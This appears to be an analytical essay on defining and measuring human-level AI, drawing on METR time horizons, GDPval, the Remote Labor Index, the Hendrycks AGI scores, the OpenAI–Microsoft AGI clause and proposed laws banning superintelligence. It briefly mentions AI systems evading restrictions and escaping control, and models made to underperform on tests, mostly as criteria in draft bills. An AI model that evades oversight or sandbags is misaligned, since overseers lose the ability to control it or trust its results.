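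Equal proportional increases in task length don't bring equal increases in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for them. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

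The test has also been running out of hard tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take people at least eight hours, though it had measured human times for only five of those 31. By February, METR was calling even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could already do almost all of it. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 hours to 66, and Lee points out that nobody could therefore tell whether progress had sped up. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

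### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the tasks don't involve dealing with other people or AI systems, and that a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few of them. He also thinks METR used too small and unrepresentative a group of people to set the times. METR accepts much of the first point, and has found that AI systems do substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

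Naam tried to measure the difference with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the companies' systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is about a thirty-third of the length he gets by extrapolating METR's results.

Some of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR's professionals are new to each task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If so, the remaining gap at OpenAI is only about threefold. The 80% figure also makes these systems look worse at longer work than they are, because their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

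METR's graph has been a reasonable guide to the direction of AI progress, although it is a poor guide to the level of ability in an ordinary job. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 13% of those four-to-eight-hour tasks, so performance on messy work has been rising quickly too. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

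*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's results from a revised set of tests. The set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At designing tests, though, the best models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so this may be a lag of a year or two rather than a permanent limit.

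### Work that people are paid for

Another way to make tests realistic is to take the tasks from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At release, the best model did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 71% of them.

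APEX-Agents, from early 2026, has harder tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, in which the agent must find what it needs among many files and programs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they don't think even a very high score would mean that AI could do a whole digital job from start to finish, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

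The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. According to Epoch AI, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which helped create the test, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good.

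When the test came out in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best rate is probably higher now.

A better harness may explain part of this rise. In the later runs, each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second AI agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent that much, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the median price of $200, and the client would still have had to find out which results were acceptable.

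Human level on the automation rate is below 100%, so a system's distance from 100% overstates its distance from human level. If two equally good illustrators drew the same poster, clients would sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. A second professional would therefore score less than 100%, and perhaps not much more than half if evaluators rarely called a tie. To find the human level, the testers would need to pay other professionals to repeat the projects and have evaluators score their work in the same way.

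The index's name is also misleading, because the index consists of separate projects, each with a written brief. A designer also has to find clients and talk them out of poor design choices. An AI system that completed every project in the index could still be unable to run a freelance business.

Grading is also difficult because it takes many of the same skills as the work. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older systems. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so a judge like this can help track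 progress, but it can't establish whether a system has reached a fixed threshold.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons for these projects but couldn't, because systems were no less successful at projects that had taken professionals longer, and may have been slightly more successful. The systems could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

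## Turning uneven abilities into one verdict

An agent might be quick at digital art but unable to transcribe music. Judging whether it is at the human level means turning those uneven results into one answer. This would be easy if every mental task drew on a single underlying quantity, because testers could measure that quantity and treat the failure at music as a quirk.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

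In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He argues that people wrongly picture it as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and future AI above them. Nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

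Among people, though, something like a single quantity does appear. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can therefore summarise many scores with one weighted sum, chosen to capture as much as possible of the differences between people. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.4, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, compared with 10% if the tests are unrelated.

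Psychologists disagree about why g exists. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate when they use some of the same ones. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more in other subjects. Under the last two theories, g summarises people's abilities without causing them, as a price index summarises prices.

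All three explanations are about human brains and lives, so they give little reason to expect the same pattern in machines. Developers can improve one ability of a program and leave another at zero. Chalmers also warns that correlations found among people may not hold in artificial systems. g describes differences among people, so we can't use it to compare a person with a machine that reasons superbly but remembers nothing from one day to the next.

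Krakauer looked for a general factor in machines by treating 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Some of this is because newer models are better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

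The general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a change. The high figures also come from very similar systems, trained by similar methods on much the same text. If Krakauer had included a chess engine and a calculator, the factor would probably have been much weaker.

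### Ten abilities with ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) accept that an AI can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, and they measure each ability separately. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into how test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a few broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

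Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each ten points out of 100. They then divided each ability's points among narrower abilities and tested two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
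| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in order, answer questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
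| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58.

The zero for long-term memory storage covers three abilities: linking new pieces of information, such as a name and a face (worth four points), remembering the gist of stories and events (three), and remembering things exactly (three). A language model's settings normally stop changing when its training ends, so it keeps nothing from a conversation afterwards. To get around this, developers have the model reread long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that they are expensive and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.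 A person who has worked from the same notes for a month hardly needs to look at them any more, whereas the model has to reread its records every time.

The scoring leaves a lot to the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that anyone can apply the definition with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers, but two careful graders could reach different totals. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, a part of reasoning worth one point. The suggested test is the Wisconsin card sorting task. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 worked out all six rules in one version of this task and all eight in another.

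Such a difference might come from how a puzzle is presented. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, found that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on another visual reasoning test when given a description in words instead of the picture. They suspect that the models reason well but have poor visual perception.

Nobody seems to have published an official score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better with a good harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would get full marks on every ability. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expected ordinary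 engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. The systems of December 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, so its score of 57 is a poor guide to their abilities.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Adding up the points is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and so have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads their definition more strictly, as requiring parity with people across the whole profile, a standard GPT-5 fails whatever its total.

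These are two settings of one formula. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The s's are the scores on the n abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to −∞ the result approaches the lowest score.

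Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean (p = 1) is 90%, and the geometric mean (p = 0) is zero because a single zero makes the whole product zero. At p = ½, we average the square roots of the scores (nine tens and a zero, which gives 9) and square the result to get 81%. If the pass mark is 80%, the same scores pass at p = ½ and fail under the geometric mean.

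The table shows what happens as the tenth ability improves while the other nine stay at 100%.

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

The geometric mean is oddly sensitive to changes near zero. Raising memory from zero to 1% of the human level adds 63 points, while raising it from 1% to 100% adds only 37.

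Fourati avoids choosing a single p by averaging the results for every p from −1 to 1. This coherence measure gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%, compared with arithmetic means of 58% (from the earlier version of the paper) and 27%. The calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of the human level. Without that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%, and with a ten-thousandth it would be 25%. The coherence measure is less sensitive to this choice, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

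Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a bad enough weakness limits everything else. This is a good reason to penalise imbalance, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be. Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves isn't a percentage of human ability, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the higher figure.

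Strict rules also magnify measurement errors. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning by the arithmetic mean, but only 19% by Fourati's weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero for adaptation. If its disputed card-sorting result earned it full marks for adaptation, the arithmetic mean would rise 10 points to 80%, and the geometric mean 57 points to 76%.

The right rule depends on how the abilities work together in the system's intended use. Its strengths make up for its weaknesses if an employer can give it only the tasks it does well, but the lowest score matters most if every task needs all ten abilities.

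The same difficulty arises with people. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy, which left him almost unable to form new lasting memories of facts and events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. His IQ, an average across several abilities, accurately reflected his reasoning but was useless for predicting whether he could hold a job.

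### Comparing minds without a single scale

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose reporting a profile of scores rather than a single total. They would give the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system beat on each of their ten faculties. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each faculty, and nobody would have to decide how much weight to give reasoning relative to memory.

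More generally, one system surpasses another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Suppose system A scores 80 for reasoning and 70 for memory, B scores 80 and 75, and C scores 99 and 40. B surpasses A however much weight we give to memory, as long as we give it some. The rule doesn't rank B and C, because C is better at reasoning and B at memory. This partly answers Kelly. Without a ladder, some pairs of minds can't be ranked, but "smarter" still has a clear meaning for other pairs.

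But the rule ranks very few pairs. If two systems' scores on ten abilities were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one would score higher on all ten would be 2 × (½)¹⁰, or one in 512. A single exception also blocks a verdict. People don't surpass squirrels under this rule, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns.

Ignoring acorns as unimportant would mean deciding which abilities count, which the rule was supposed to avoid. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level intelligence" on these grounds, since people don't agree on the tasks or how to combine them. The rule is therefore more useful for confirming that one system surpasses another than for ruling it out. A system at least as good as people at everything on a long list would deserve the verdict under any sensible weighting.

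Kelly doubts that any system could do this. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, and proposes measuring AI by how quickly it learns important new tasks. But trade-offs constrain software less than they constrain machinery. A language model that is bad at chess can run a chess engine, while a forklift can't turn into a sewing machine. A system made of many specialists could be very good at many things if some part of it could choose the right specialist for each task.

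Chalmers instead replies that his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale, only two specific capacities. Systems with more of the first, G, must be able to build systems with proportionately more G. Programming ability might be an example. The second, H, is something we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it must keep rising as G rises, even if slowly. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will grow from one generation of systems to the next and H will rise with it, unless something intervenes. If H rises by one point each time G doubles, a thousandfold increase in G would add about ten points to H.

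This argument compares systems on one capacity at a time, so squirrels' skill with acorns doesn't affect it. But the link between G and H matters a great deal, because without it the result might be programs that are brilliant at writing programs and no better at anything else. Chalmers finds a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and he calls the strength of such correlations an open question. He adds that a system good at designing others might not need H itself if it could design a system that had it.

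Kelly's objection is therefore strongest against claims that AI is smarter overall than people. Someone worried about a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, can ask whether AI has surpassed people at it without using the word "intelligence".

### Why there may be no moment of equality

Machines and people are often about equal at a single task at some point, as when the best chess program's rating passed the best human's in 2006, but they may never be about equal across the full range of abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because existing systems already are.

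Suppose a system can handle programming projects as long as a person can, and that this length doubles every year. Its long-term memory is far below ours and takes five years to reach the human level. If "human-level" requires every ability to be at least human, the system qualifies only at the end of those five years, when it can handle programming projects 32 times as long as a person can and has a mix of abilities very unlike a person's.

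The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues hides this, because it gives no marks for surpassing a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already scored ten out of ten for mathematics in 2025, so no later success in mathematics, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, could raise its successors' scores. A total of 100% would show that an AI's weaknesses had gone, but not how far its strengths exceeded the human level.

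Anyone who waits for AI to match people in every ability before taking warning could therefore wait too long. A system with a bad memory might already do most of a laboratory's work, with people reminding it of recent events. By the time its memory matched a person's, it might already beat the best people at all but a few abilities.

### A boundary without a sharp line

Even if people agreed on a list of abilities and a rule for combining them, it would be hard to defend a particular pass mark. Some scores are clearly high enough, but raising a system's score by a hundredth of a point surely can't take it from below human level to human level. If no such step ever makes the difference, then no number of steps does, which wrongly implies that a system starting at GPT-4's score could never reach human level through small improvements. This is a version of an ancient Greek puzzle about how many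 grains of sand make a heap.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact line but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine thinks there are many acceptable places to draw the line. On his view, "this is a heap" is true if it is true for every acceptable line, false if it is false for every acceptable line, and otherwise neither true nor false.

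Fine's approach suits uneven abilities well, because we can treat each reasonable combination of averaging rule and pass mark as one way of drawing the line. If the standard is an average adult, GPT-4 fails under every combination, since it scores 27% by the most generous of the rules above and close to zero by the stricter ones. A system at or above the median on every ability passes under every combination. The system with nine perfect scores and no memory passes under some and fails under others, so it is a borderline case. More testing wouldn't change that, because we already know its scores.

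Some cases can be clear even when others are borderline, just as noon is clearly daytime even though dusk is hard to classify. Todd accepts that the scales for breadth and skill are continuous and that any line on them is partly arbitrary, but thinks the human level is a natural place for one. An AI that can do only some of what people do remains a tool for them, whereas one that can do almost all of it could work independently. Chalmers says his argument also works without a sharp line, because the chain of ever better designers can start from any system that is clearly more intelligent than any person and also more intelligent than its own creator.

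## Writing the threshold into contracts, bets and laws

Unlike a philosopher, a court has to decide borderline cases, because somebody either owes the money or doesn't. Anyone who makes a payment or a prison sentence depend on whether AI has reached the human level therefore needs wording that people will read the same way even when they want opposite verdicts.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public in 2026 at the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026). VentureBeat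 reported that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover it.

In 2019 the vagueness of this definition didn't seem to matter. People in the industry considered AGI a fantasy, so Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause, according to The Information. By 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and built products such as Copilot on its models. Fortune (2025) mentions reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration of AGI. The fear was reasonable, because OpenAI would have made the decision while having a large financial interest in it, and the definition can honestly be read in more than one way. The imaginary system Quill, for example, meets the charter's definition only if physical work doesn't count.

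According to The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold to their agreement in 2023, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is an absurd measure of intelligence, but it makes sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would lose access only once OpenAI could pay what it owed. Because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, there was still room to argue about forecasts. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI was still losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

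A new agreement in October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). It also reduced how much would change once AGI was verified. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

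A panel takes the decision away from a party with a stake in it, but doesn't make the question any clearer. The companies didn't publish a new definition or explain how they would choose the experts. Five experts who agreed about everything Quill could do might still split three to two over whether it was AGI, so the choice of one expert could decide the outcome.

In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that its licence would last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause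 had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The payments therefore didn't depend on whether Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was right when he spoke of AGI that September.

The main advantage of the dates is that they don't depend on what AI can do, so OpenAI no longer has a contractual reason to exaggerate its progress, and Microsoft has none to play it down.

### Bets and forecasting questions

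A bet about AI needs a threshold as well as a date, because the bettors disagree about what will happen by then. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, for charity. Their rules are much stricter than those of Jones and Bergen's experiments. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. At least two judges must take the machine for a human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

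These rules leave little room for dispute, but the result depends a lot on luck. If the machine were exactly as humanlike as the people, so that the judges ranked all four at random, it would meet the ranking requirement only about 56% of the time. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats doesn't settle the bet, because a judge with two hours can test many things that don't come up in small talk.

Metaculus took a different approach and combined several tests. For its question about the first "weakly general" AI, a single system must do all of the following:

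- Pass a conversation test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd questions, which mostly ask what a pronoun refers to.
- Do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
- Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

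Language models had passed 90% on Winograd questions by 2022. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT section, better than about 89% of students. But a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, which arguably disqualifies GPT-4's score. Programs had explored all the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* by 2018, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. The Loebner Prize stopped after 2019, which left forecasters arguing about what would count as an equivalent.

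Metaculus also has a harder question, about the first "general" AI. It requires a two-hour Turing test, the assembly of a model Ferrari, strong programming and an average of 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject. Leading models passed the 90% average in 2024. The 75% minimum is difficult partly because the exam itself contains errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues found them in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that is good at virology could still fail.

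Requiring every test, as Metaculus does, is like judging a system by its lowest score, so one badly written test can hold up the whole verdict. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a more forgiving rule in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately.
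2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert.
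7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. Brundage can miss at most two tasks and still win. Three of the tasks require prize-winning quality, so he needs AI to complete at least one of those three.

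The judges don't have to rule before the end of 2027, but the results of 2026 already show where they might disagree. Claude's 17 million lines of Lean are good evidence for the tenth task, although converting any published proof is a different job from writing a new one. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC Prize's small games is weaker evidence about "almost any" video game. The sixth task may be hard to judge because it is much harder to show that a program has no bugs than to show that it has one. The ninth could cause the biggest argument, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, Alpöge guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Fields medallists deny that solving a famous problem always brings new understanding.

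### Banning superintelligence

A criminal law needs more precise wording than a bet, because a badly worded law could put someone in prison, while a badly worded bet might only send money to the wrong charity. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, didn't have to be as precise as a law. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". People can sign this without agreeing exactly where the line is, but a developer couldn't use it to work out which training run would be illegal.

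The following March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in a draft bill that avoided the problem by halting the construction of AI data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to ban superintelligence itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, at first defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill later that month, their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". Both versions also included AI capable of disempowering humanity.

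Quill would be illegal under the first wording, because it matches people at a very broad range of tasks. Under the second, its legality would depend on which people the law refers to, because Quill beats most skilled people at 90 tasks out of 100 but beats the best of them only at proving theorems. A developer would badly want to know whether its system was legal, since people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

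Another part of the bill would apply well before superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

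Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, citing the sponsors' own press release, which stated that AI models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is right about hacking. Whether it is right about research depends on what the words mean, since OpenAI's agents already do some research tasks on their own but certainly not all of them. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is no clearer. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. A month before, Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration. The same trait might therefore cover one company's models and not another's.

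The sponsors might reply that they mean to cover today's systems. Casar said the bill would immediately halt some dangerous abilities, including the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". But then most of the bill's effect would come from the precursor rule, and the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter. A law that bans existing products may be justified, but its supporters have to defend that ban, not only the ban on something nobody has built.

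A vague definition does less harm when less depends on it. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill would have the government assess systems that might work alone for long periods, match human cognition across most domains and modify themselves to escape control. Officials who misjudged a borderline system under that bill would assess it unnecessarily or miss a useful assessment, but nobody would go to prison for building it.

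The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that on 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He also promised to encourage superintelligence. An executive order of 29 September then told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a term that now covers even spam filters. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained. It wouldn't alter a law that defines its own terms, but in a contract that doesn't define "superintelligence", the word could now mean either AI that surpasses humans or any AI at all.

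### What drafters can use instead

| Substitute | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody can dispute it | It ignores what AI can do |
| Revenue or profit | Accountants can check it | A narrow product can earn a fortune, and a dangerous system may earn nothing |
| Computing power | Officials can often estimate it before training starts | The same computing power buys more ability every year |
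| Named abilities | They can match the danger | Someone has to design and run the tests |
| A panel of judges | It can handle cases nobody foresaw | The verdict depends on who is on it |

Computing power appeals to lawmakers because it can be expressed as a number. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American bill on GovInfo covers data centres that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after four years a developer can reach the same ability with 1/81 of the computing power, and a fixed limit would miss that system. Lawmakers could keep up by lowering the limit every year, but the law would then cover more small companies and harmless models.

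Named abilities don't go out of date in this way, but they have to be defined with numbers. Instead of "automate", a law could refer to a system that completes, without help, 90% of a fixed set of research tasks that each take an expert a week. Sanders and Reason could then agree about whether a particular model qualified, even if they still disagreed about banning it. The law would also have to specify the harness, since changing it affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 so much. The sponsors' first summary partly dealt with this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify, though lawyers could argue about the meaning of "easily" too. Someone other than the developer should run the test, because a developer facing prison would have a strong incentive to make its model do badly.

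Drafters can also combine a measure that is easy to apply with a better one. Computing power could determine which systems need testing, and the test results could determine which of those systems a company may build or sell. The developer of a harmless model above the computing limit would then have to test it but would not face a ban. Dangerous models below the limit would still go untested, so the limit should be low enough that many of the models tested turn out to be safe.

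## Judging the claims that the threshold has been crossed

Several prominent people have declared since 2023 that AI has reached the human level. To check such a claim, we need to know which definition it uses, which people it compares AI with, and whether the evidence fits both.

### Generality in 2023

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were already AGI. They defined AGI by generality alone, so they didn't need a reference human to compare the models with. They likened the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers are far faster and more reliable.

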